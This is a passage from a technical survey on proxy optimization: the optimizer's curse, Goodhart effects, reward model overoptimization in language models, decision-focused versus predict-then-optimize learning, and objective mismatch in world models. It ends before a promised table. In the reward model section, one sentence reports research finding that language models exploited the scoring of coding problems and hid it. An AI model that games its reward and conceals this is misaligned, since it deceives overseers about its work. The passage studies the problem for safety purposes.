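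The effect does not depend on the bell curve or on equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Write v for true values and v̂ for estimates. Let i be the option that looks best and j the one that is best. Then

v̂_i − v_i ≥ v̂_i − v_j ≥ v̂_j − v_j

The first step holds because v_j is at least v_i, and the second because v̂_i is at least v̂_j. The errors do not affect which option is truly best, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The disappointment on the left is therefore at least zero on average.

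A decision-maker can be disappointed by a choice without having reason to regret it. When every option is worth 0, the decision-maker loses nothing by choosing any of them, but is too optimistic about the one chosen. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and each mistake loses 1 or 2. The expected disappointment is then 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the options are 3 apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is only 0.07.

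Errors that all the estimates share do less damage. If one wrong assumption about oil prices raises the estimate for every oil field equally, the ranking stays the same, so the error doesn't affect which field the search selects.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior belief. Suppose the options' true values average 0, with a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + error variance). An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, so the second option is better. Choosing by these adjusted values removes the expected disappointment. If every estimate is equally noisy, though, the ranking does not change, and the adjustment only corrects what the decision-maker expects. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability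 distributions.

### Why a small average error is not enough

In the example with 1,000 options, the average size of an error is 0.80, the same as with one option, but the error at the chosen option averages 3.24. Testing the estimates on typical options would give 0.80, but the decision depends on the 3.24.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a program generates responses whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy scores 999 in every 1,000 of them exactly right. The remaining one is worthless, but the proxy gives it a score of 10, so the proxy's average error is 0.01. The program then generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

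| Responses generated | Chance that the chosen one is worthless | Average true value of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but choosing among 30 responses nearly doubles the true value, while choosing among 5,000 destroys it. The error at the chosen response cannot exceed the sum of all n errors, so on average it is at most n times the average error. With 1,000 responses that limit is 10 and the actual figure is 6.3, so the guarantee is weak because the error at the chosen response really is large. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on regret for linear costs still holds, but it uses the length of the vector of all the errors, which grows with the number of options even when the average error does not. A planner that searches a learned world model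 has the same problem with the model's errors.

Further optimisation does not always do harm, even when the proxy is noisy. If the true value and the error are independent and normal with mean 0,

average true value at a given score = score × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)]

With equal variances, half of every gain in the score is real and the rest is noise, so the true value never falls as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this changes when large errors are more common than large true values. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines these strengths of the effect without assuming that the error is independent of the goal.

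Whether a proxy is safe depends on its rarest and largest errors. A test on a few hundred typical cases will usually miss an error that occurs once in 1,000.

### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any noise, by measuring only part of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, where people want more of each. The designer can include only some of them in the proxy. The attributes compete for a limited resource, and none can fall below its minimum.

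Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The theorem depends on that exchange being possible.

Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below 0.

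| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.81 | 18.81 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system uses spare resources, which helps everyone. Then it takes resources from diversity and well-being, which still raises true utility until all four are equal. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, eventually below where it started.

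Their main theorem gives a condition under which the final outcome can be arbitrarily bad. The condition, compactness, is that for every utility level u, the set of states within the resource limit and worth at least u is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that exceeds the resource limit or is worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility down to u or below, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to satisfy the condition.

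The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but criticises this condition. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, however little beauty there is. If beauty can fall to −100, optimising the proxy gives a total of about −96, as the theorem predicts. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the total is 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each (a total of 6) but better than starting with 2 of each (a total of 4). Compactness holds in all these cases, so it does not determine whether the proxy does harm. That depends on how low beauty can fall and on the starting point.

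The compactness assumption also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps utility between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, so optimising the proxy leads to the same bad state, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal balance: in every state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot reach the best state.
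- Actual balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then ends with a worse state than doing nothing.

The recommendation system meets both conditions. The best state has 5 units of everything, and with no diversity the total could be at most 17.32, below the starting 18. Actual balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, so it also covers utility functions with a worst value.

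These conditions make the argument more precise but narrower. Somebody has to judge whether the present state is balanced enough. Neth expects it to be because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, but that reason is weaker where things are going badly. The results also describe only where optimisation ends up, so a designer cannot use them to work out how long it will be useful. And some incomplete proxies are harmless. If true utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, the state that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility.

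### Learned reward models

Researchers have measured this rise and fall most carefully in language models. Developers want a model to give responses that people prefer, but asking people about every response would be slow. So they ask people to compare some pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict which one a person would choose, and optimise the language model to score highly on the reward model.

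Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, so they could check the true reward as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy using both best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

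They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average over the new model's responses of log(new probability / old probability). It is 0 if the model has not changed, and for best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

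Here α determines the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model five times as large gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

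Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different mechanisms. They link α to the regressional effect, in which normally distributed noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. That warning matters more now because language models have exploited the scoring of coding problems and hidden that they were doing so, according to 2025 research that Neth cites.

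*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall more clearly than they support any one formula.

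Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on the KL divergence and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, they prove that

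gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term comes from the same calculation as the optimiser's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of those suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the other responses, so the best guess is that they are average. The best possible choice is then the highest of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, which is at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

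In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters was the judge, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each proxy could reach. Without noise in the labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for a curve in √M. The difference between the √(log M) and log M curves was statistically significant only for the larger proxies.

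If the gain is proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40%. More data therefore delays over-optimisation but is an inefficient way to prevent it. Aouad and colleagues also used the judge to find each peak, which a developer with only the proxy could not do.

Their theory also suggests that optimising harder need not eventually do harm. The proxy in their proof gives each response its average true reward given the comparisons, the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommended. With that proxy, optimising beyond the limit set by the data brings almost no further gain, but the true reward does not fall. The fall in the measured curves therefore comes from reward models that give unfamiliar responses high scores without evidence.

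Neither of these studies used human judges. Both measure the gap between a reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues point out another gap, between the labels and what people actually want. For example, a person may prefer an answer that only looks right.

### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest reply is to optimise less. Under Aouad and colleagues' bound, K should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In practice, p is hard to know. Neth considers stopping when things start getting worse, which requires less information. But this still requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, and the harm may appear late or have another cause.

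Developers also commonly reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence, to keep the language model close to familiar behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this raised the proxy's score at any given divergence but not the true reward, so it helped no more than stopping early. They caution that the result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so no single limit on divergence suits both methods. Even within a tight limit, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

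Collecting new comparisons during optimisation should help more. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and retrain the reward model at each one, the reinforcement learning formula predicts β × d × log k more true reward. This assumes α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In the example with one faulty score in 1,000, it works only if the standard is modest. A program that accepts the first response to score at least 0.9 gets an average true value of 0.94, as good as choosing the best of 30, and only about 1% of the responses it accepts are worthless. Raising the standard to 0.99 lowers the average to 0.90, and raising it to 0.999 lowers it to 0.50, because half of the responses that pass are then faulty.

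Ben-Haim recommends a version that takes the uncertainty of each estimate into account. It chooses the option that would still meet a requirement under the largest error:

robustness = (estimate − requirement) / size of a typical error

Suppose one option has an estimate of 10 and a typical error of 4, and another has an estimate of 8 and a typical error of 1. If the requirement is 6, their robustness (the margin above the requirement divided by the typical error) is 1 and 2, so the second is safer despite its lower estimate. If the requirement is above about 7.33, the first is safer. When all the errors are the same size, choosing the most robust option means choosing the highest estimate, so the optimiser's curse applies again.

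For proxies that leave something out, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant. In the recommendation example, the system would stop at a true utility of 19.48, when it has used up the spare resources. The designer could also change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, the attribute with the lowest value has the highest sensitivity, so a designer who kept directing resources there would reach the best state, where all four attributes are at 5, and stop. They prove more generally that trading between the most and least sensitive attributes, with the others held constant, leads to the best state if returns diminish in the right way.

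Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies has a similar weakness, since all of them can omit the same thing. Aouad and colleagues report that combining several reward models, or lowering scores where there is little evidence, can reduce over-optimisation. They also report an earlier proof that requiring a proxy that can never mislead is too strict to be useful, because only trivial or equivalent rewards qualify.

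### When the stated cost is itself a stand-in

Decision-focused learning removes the mismatch between the training loss and the stated cost of a decision, but it cannot fix a mismatch between the stated cost and what people want. According to Neth, anyone who optimises faces a dilemma, because an objective that includes everything that matters is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down leaves something out. Regret is the narrow kind, because a computer can calculate it only from costs that somebody has listed.

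Suppose that route A in the two-route problem passes a school, and that each trip does harm worth 6 that the stated cost of 5 leaves out. Route A then costs 11, so the driver should take route B at every traffic level except 4. While nobody has noticed the harm, the least-squares line 4x − 2 has an average regret of 1.8 on the true cost. The line 3x − 2, which has no regret on the stated cost, has an average regret of 0.4 on the true cost, so training on an incomplete cost still helped here.

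Once the driver adds the missing 6, the least-squares line becomes the better of the two and leads to the right route every day. The other line's error at traffic level 4, which was harmless before the correction, now leads the driver to take route B there and lose 5 on one day in five. Anyone who expects to correct the objective later should therefore keep the original data and retrain after each correction, or keep some weight on squared error from the start.

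Measuring regret on the stated cost would not reveal the harm to the school under either line. If the omitted attributes compete with the stated ones for resources, a better predictor can make the outcome worse, because it helps the solver get closer to the plan that sacrifices them. Planners can limit this by adding constraints, such as a cap on the number of trips past the school. They can set a cap without putting a price on the harm, but they need to know about the school to do so.

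## How wrong must a model be before decision training wins?

Suppose the stated cost is the true objective, so regret measures what people care about. Whether to predict first or train on decisions then depends mainly on how the model's error compares with the noise in the data, which is about 1/√n with n observations. Predicting first gives lower regret when the error is much smaller than the noise, and decision training does when it is much larger. The same imperfect model can therefore favour predicting first with 50 observations and decision training with 5,000.

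### When the model is right

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three methods for problems with nonlinear costs:

- Predict-then-optimise fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood, then takes the decision that would be best if that distribution were true.
- Decision training fits the same kind of distribution, but chooses the parameters whose decisions would have cost least on the past data.
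- Direct optimisation uses no model and takes whichever decision would have cost least on the past data.

Their main theorem applies when the model class contains the true distribution. With enough data, predict-then-optimise has stochastically smaller regret than decision training, which in turn does at least as well as direct optimisation. "Stochastically smaller" means that the chance of regret exceeding any given threshold is no higher. This is stronger than having lower average regret, because it rules out the possibility that predict-then-optimise usually does better but is more likely to fail badly.

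All three regrets shrink as 1/n, so the theorem multiplies them by n before comparing them. The cost curve is flat near the best decision, so regret grows with the square of the error in the parameters. The method with the least noisy parameter estimates has the lowest regret. When the model is correct and the sample is large, that method is maximum likelihood, by the Cramér–Rao bound.

The newsvendor problem shows the size of the advantage. As before, each unit costs 2 to order and each lost sale costs 10, so the best order is the 80% quantile of demand. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution, whose only parameter is its mean m. The 80% quantile is then m × log 5, or about 1.61m.

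Maximum likelihood estimates m as the average of past demand. Decision training looks for the order that would have been cheapest on past days, which is the 80% quantile of the sample. (Every order corresponds to exactly one value of m, so decision training and direct optimisation coincide here.) If the true mean is 19, the average regret in large samples is about

maximum likelihood: 49/n

decision training: 76/n

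Decision training needs about 54% more data than maximum likelihood to reach the same regret, because it uses only whether each past demand was above or below the order, while maximum likelihood uses the size of every demand.

With several products, direct optimisation falls further behind. Elmachtoub and colleagues compared the methods on two products whose demand was normally distributed, with means of 3 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of unmet demand cost 5 and each unsold unit cost 1. The demand distribution was known except for a single number, θ, which set both means. As the sample grows, the chance that n times the regret exceeds 1 approaches 25% for maximum likelihood, 44% for decision training and 74% for direct optimisation, which has to estimate each order separately. Over 500 simulations, maximum likelihood had the lowest average regret and direct optimisation the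 highest, even in small samples.

The theorem also covers problems with constraints and problems where the decision depends on features such as the weather. With features, plain direct optimisation no longer makes sense, because it can pick the perfect decision for every past case and give no guidance for new ones. In practice, that leaves the two methods that use a model.

### When the model is wrong

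If the model class doesn't contain the true distribution, the ranking reverses in large samples. Maximum likelihood approaches the member of the class with the highest average log-likelihood, and its efficiency only reduces the noise around those wrong parameters. Decision training approaches the member whose decisions have the lowest true cost, so its limit can't be worse. Direct optimisation isn't restricted to decisions that are optimal under some member of the class, and its regret goes to zero. This half of the result follows almost directly from the definitions.

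Suppose the newsvendor still uses an exponential model, but demand is really 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The average is still 19.

| | Maximum likelihood | Decision training |
|---|---|---|
| Average demand in the model | 19 | 6.2 |
| Average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 3.94 | 4.89 |
| Order | 30.6 | 10 |
| Average cost that the model predicts | 99.2 | 32.4 |
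| True average cost | 130.6 | 110 |

Maximum likelihood estimates the average demand of 19 exactly, which leads to an order of 1.61 × 19 = 30.6 units. About 20 of those units go to waste on nine days out of ten. The best order is 10, because each unit beyond that costs 2 and saves 10 on only one day in ten. An exponential model leads to that order only if its mean is 6.2, about a third of the true average.

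The decision-trained model predicts a cost of 32.4 when the true cost is 110. A manager could use it to place orders but not to set a budget. The maximum-likelihood model also underestimates its own cost, but by much less.

These figures assume unlimited data. With only four days of data, decision training orders 100 units if demand was high on at least one day, which happens 34% of the time. Its average cost is 141, compared with 131 for maximum likelihood. With 12 days, decision training averages 120 and maximum likelihood 131. So maximum likelihood can do better when data are very scarce, even with a model this wrong.

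Elmachtoub and colleagues tested misspecification on several problems, mostly with 10 to 50 observations and 50 or 100 repetitions:

- In a newsvendor problem with five products, the model assumed standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, when all five were really 1.
- A second version capped the total order at 40 units and used a different set of wrong standard deviations.
- A third let demand depend on two features. Demand was normally distributed, but the model assumed a uniform distribution.
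- In a portfolio problem with two assets, the model had their standard deviations the wrong way round.

Some of these errors are very large. In the portfolio problem, an investor who has the average returns right but the risks swapped would put about 15% of the money in the safer asset, when the best share is about 75%. At every sample size tested, maximum likelihood had the lowest regret when the models were correct and the highest when they were wrong.

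Decision training can beat maximum likelihood and still leave most of the regret. In the five-product problem, the best possible average cost is about 7.5. With unlimited data, the regret above that cost is 7.6 for maximum likelihood and 6.8 for decision training. Changing the loss removes only about a tenth of the regret because the model has one number to adjust and four wrong standard deviations. Direct optimisation removes all of the regret. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that, with linear costs, replacing a bad model reduced regret more than changing its loss did.

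### The border between the two cases

Elmachtoub and colleagues also varied the five-product model between the correct version and the wrong one. Maximum likelihood did best when the model was close to correct. As the model moved further from the correct version, the order of the three methods gradually reversed, and more data stopped reducing the regret of the two methods that use a model.

The 2023 theorem can't describe this gradual change. It fixes the model's error and lets the sample grow without limit, so even a tiny error eventually matters more than the noise. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead let the error shrink in proportion to 1/n^α as the sample grows. This is a mathematical device for keeping the model's error and the noise comparable, not a claim that collecting more data changes the world.

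If α is above ½, the model's error shrinks faster than the noise, and maximum likelihood has the lowest regret. If α is below ½, the model's error dominates, and direct optimisation does best. At α = ½, the error and the noise are of the same order, and the average regret is the sum of a part caused by noise and a part caused by the wrong model. Maximum likelihood has the smallest noise part and the largest model part, direct optimisation has the reverse, and decision training is in between on both.

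Applying this to the five-product problem gives the position of the border. Let the model assume standard deviations of 1 + 4ε, 1 + 3ε, 1 + 2ε, 1 + ε and 1, so that ε = 0 is the correct model and ε = 1 is the wrong one described above. For small ε, the average regret is roughly

| Method | Part from noise | Part from the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.75/n | 21.0ε² |
| Decision training | 1.67/n | 15.9ε² |
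| Direct optimisation | 8.34/n | 0 |

Decision training overtakes maximum likelihood when nε² reaches about 0.18, and direct optimisation overtakes both at about 0.42. With 50 observations, decision training is the best of the three only if ε is between about 0.06 and 0.09, where the model overstates the first standard deviation by about 24% to 37%. With 5,000 observations, it is the best only if the overstatement is 2.4% to 3.7%.

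The range of model error in which decision training wins is narrow because direct optimisation also performs well on this problem. Where features make direct optimisation unusable, decision training remains better however large the error becomes. The exact numbers depend on the costs and the model, but the 1/√n scaling holds across the smooth problems that Lan and colleagues study. Under this scaling, an unchanged model's errors matter more relative to the noise as the amount of data grows.

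Lan and colleagues tested this on a newsvendor problem with α set to 2, 0.5 and 0.1. With 100 observations, these correspond to errors of 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.63 on their scale. For both kinds of error they tried, maximum likelihood did best at α = 2, decision training at α = 0.5 and direct optimisation at α = 0.1. The theory predicts the results at α = 2 and α = 0.1 but doesn't determine which method does best at α = 0.5, so decision training won't necessarily do best in every balanced problem.

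### Errors that do not matter

The effect of a model's error on decisions depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Lan and colleagues prove that if the error points in a direction that a change in the model's parameters can reproduce, its effect on the decision is negligible compared with the noise, whichever method is used.

In their example, the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, while the true density is proportional to

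max(1 + tz, 0) × exp(−z²/2)

This is not a normal distribution for any t above 0, but for small t it is almost the same as one with mean t. Maximum likelihood finds that mean, so the decision is almost right. The wrong standard deviations in the five-product problem make the decision worse than this because changing θ moves the means but can't narrow the spread.

A statistical test that rejects the model is weak evidence that decision training will do better. With enough data, such a test will reject almost any model, including one whose errors don't affect the decision.

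*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) instead measures misspecification by its effect on cost. It defines δ as the true cost of the decision that maximum likelihood approaches, minus the true cost of the one that decision training approaches. In the exponential example, δ is 130.6 − 110 = 20.6.

They find two advantages for decision training under misspecification. The first is that its cost approaches a lower limit, an advantage measured by δ. The second is that, for smooth costs, noise affects its cost less. Decision training settles at the lowest cost its parameters can reach, where the cost curve is flat, so its cost approaches the limit at a rate of 1/n. Maximum likelihood usually settles where the curve slopes, so its cost fluctuates around its own limit by about 1/√n. In the exponential example, at an order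 of 30.6, each extra unit adds 1 to the average cost, so noise in the order changes the cost by about the same amount.

When the model is nearly right, maximum likelihood can keep a smaller advantage over decision training. It may be less likely to produce very large regret, even if decision training would have slightly lower regret with unlimited data. A hospital that fears one disastrous decision more than many slightly poor ones could reasonably prefer maximum likelihood.

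### Robust decisions and larger prediction errors

The methods compared so far all choose decisions as if the fitted model were correct. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) also changes the decision rule. Its solver minimizes the worst-case cost over all cost vectors within a certain distance of the prediction. This is equivalent to adding (γ/2)‖w‖² to the predicted cost of a plan w, where a larger γ means more caution. The solver is another form of Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe's smoothed solver, but this method also uses it to make the real decisions.

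The study compared the new method with least squares, SPO+, and a version that trained for the ordinary solver and added caution only at the end. On transportation and portfolio problems, the new method had the lowest or close to the lowest decision loss in all reported settings. Its advantage was clearest with few samples, many decision variables, and stronger misspecification.

The comparison with caution added at the end is the most informative, because both versions could choose from the same set of cautious solvers and differed only in whether training took the solver into account. The version whose training did so had better results, which supports matching the training to the decision rule, beyond any benefit from caution itself.

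The larger prediction errors that often accompanied these decisions may be partly due to scale. In one standard setting, the prediction that minimizes the method's training loss is exactly twice the average cost. A model can therefore have a large prediction error without having learned less about which plan is best.

The advantage with few samples is consistent with the 2023 theorem, in which decision training needs more data, because the theorem assumes a correct model and compares methods that use the same decision rule. Caution also makes the decision less sensitive to noise, and the study's bounds on the error from limited data shrink as γ grows. But too much caution, beyond a certain γ, can lead to a worse predictor even with unlimited data.

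### Predicting first, then fine-tuning on decisions

One compromise is to train the model to predict first, then train it on decisions for a while. The first stage uses all the information in the data, and the second moves the model's errors to where they do less harm.

The five-product problem shows how much this could help. Let λ be the share of the distance that fine-tuning covers between the maximum-likelihood parameter and the decision-trained one. Some regret remains whatever λ is. The rest is roughly

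0.92λ²/n + 5.1ε²(1 − λ)²

The first term is the extra noise from decision training, and the second is the extra cost of staying near the maximum-likelihood fit. The sum is lowest at

λ = nε² / (nε² + 0.18)

If the model is correct, λ is 0 and fine-tuning only does harm. If the model's error is large compared with the noise, λ is close to 1. Where pure prediction training and pure decision training tie, going halfway between them halves the part of the regret that depends on θ. Total regret falls by only about 10%, because most of it comes from errors that θ can't fix.

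In practice nobody knows ε, so developers would have to choose when to stop by checking decisions on held-out data. The theory supports fine-tuning only if it stops at a well-chosen point. Continuing until the training loss stops falling amounts to decision training from a better starting point.

The experimental support for fine-tuning after ordinary prediction training is indirect. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* reports that a second stage of training on the cost of the cautious decisions improved results on new data. Gupta and Huang also started their runs from an earlier solution. But in both cases the first stage already used a loss designed for decisions.

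Like any adjustment made after the first stage, fine-tuning only the model's final output can't recover distinctions that the first stage discarded. To recover them, developers would have to retrain the part of the model that groups the cases.

They should also keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. In the newsvendor example, decision training lowers the model's estimate of average demand from the correct 19 to 6.2. They would use the fine-tuned version to set tomorrow's order and the original for budgets and for decisions with different costs.

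### Telling which case applies

A practitioner can estimate the difference directly by training the same model both ways and comparing the cost of the decisions on held-out data. Comparing costs day by day is best because both methods face the same demand. Mandi and colleagues have published code for this kind of comparison and a benchmark of eleven methods on seven problems.

In the exponential example, ordering 30.6 instead of 10 costs 41 more on a low-demand day and 165 less on a high-demand day. On average it costs 20.6 more, with a standard deviation of about 62. About 36 held-out days are enough to make the average difference twice its standard error, a common standard for taking a difference seriously.

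Near the border, the comparison is much harder. The two methods' decisions then differ by about 1/√n and their average costs by about 1/n, while the noise in a test on m held-out days is about 1/√(nm). Detecting the difference would take a test set several times larger than the training set. It would usually make more sense to train on the extra data, and choosing the wrong method raises the average cost only slightly anyway.

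A quicker check, which requires no decision training, measures how the held-out decision cost changes when the parameters move slightly from their maximum-likelihood values. With a correct model and plenty of data, the average slope is close to zero. In the exponential example, one more unit of stock adds 2 to the cost on a low-demand day and saves 8 on a high-demand day, so the average slope is 1, which again takes about 36 days to detect. A clear slope suggests that decision training would help. A slope near zero doesn't prove that the model is right, because it may still have errors that its parameters can't fix.

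To detect those errors, the practitioner needs a richer model for comparison. If the original model's decisions stop improving as the training set grows, while the richer model's keep improving, the original model class is too small, and replacing the model may be the better remedy. With little data, however, Elmachtoub and colleagues caution in their 2023 paper that a correct model may need so many parameters that a small, wrong one makes better decisions.

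It is unclear how much of this applies to large neural networks. The models in the experiments by Lan and colleagues and in the 2023 paper had one to three parameters. The theorems assume a single best setting of the parameters, with the loss rising in every direction away from it. In the simplest version of the 2023 theorem, this means the model can't have more parameters than the decision has dimensions. Large networks break these assumptions because many different parameter settings give the same predictions, and training rarely finds the exact minimum of either loss.

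A large network flexible enough to represent the truth may still behave like a misspecified model, because limited data or early stopping keeps it from learning that truth. The 99-to-1 experiments of Autor and colleagues used much larger networks but did not train on regret. Finding where decision training starts to win for large networks would require training them both ways at several sizes and sample sizes, then comparing the true cost of their decisions. The theorems reviewed here do not establish whether a bigger network would strengthen the case for predicting first, by reducing the model's error, or for decision training, by leaving more errors whose distribution depends on the loss.

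## Does lower prediction error give better planning?

The theorems on decision training do not cover large neural networks, including most world models, so the evidence about these networks comes from experiments. Researchers measure how accurately a model predicts, then count how often a planner using it reaches the goal.

### The study that named objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its name. The researchers collected 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. All came from PETS, a method that trains neural networks to predict the next state and then plans with them. For each model, the researchers compared the log-likelihood of its one-step predictions with the reward a planner earned using it.

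Whether better prediction went with higher reward depended on the test data. Models with a higher likelihood on states from expert runs tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. There was no clear trend when likelihood was averaged over states spread across everything the system could do, which include many that a good controller never visits.

On cart-pole, the best point to stop training for reward was also very different from the best point for validation loss. After 500 passes through the data, the loss was still slowly improving, but the reward had already started to fall.

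Lambert and colleagues then took a cart-pole model that achieved a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. That layer holds about 1% of the model's parameters. The changes they found reduced the reward to 98 and slightly raised the likelihood. This proves that two models can predict equally well and plan very differently. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, which does not search for changes that lower the reward.

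Their proposed remedy gives more weight to transitions near the best trajectory:

weight = constant × e^(−distance from the best trajectory)

The method improved the reward with small training sets, but the results became more variable with larger ones. Training only on points very close to the best trajectory made the planner worse, because the model was unreliable when the controller strayed from that trajectory. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, so Lambert and colleagues considered it impractical for most tasks. Measuring likelihood on whole trajectories instead of random transitions was simpler, and it slightly strengthened the correlation between likelihood and reward.

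In 2023, Wei, Lambert and colleagues cited several studies in which more accurate predictions did not consistently lead to better actions. Those studies were mostly about models that predict observations or physical states.

### What further training buys

Many of the world models that researchers tested in 2026 predict embeddings of observations rather than the observations themselves. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and predicts the embedding of the next image. The scale of its prediction error therefore depends on the embeddings it learns. In the extreme case, it could give every image the same embedding and predict perfectly. Training normally includes a penalty to prevent this. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing that penalty from one model lowered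 its prediction error by four orders of magnitude and made planning worse on every task.

Most of these studies use the same planner, the cross-entropy method. In a typical set-up it draws 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The cost is the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of a picture of the goal:

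cost = ‖predicted embedding − goal embedding‖²

In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) studied a JEPA called LeWorldModel. To measure its prediction error in physical units, they trained a decoder to read positions and angles from the embeddings of real images, then froze it and applied it to the predicted embeddings. They trained the released model for five more epochs (passes through the data) in three separate runs.

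The table shows their results on PushT, a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The last column covers only tasks where the block starts in a place that is rare in the training data.

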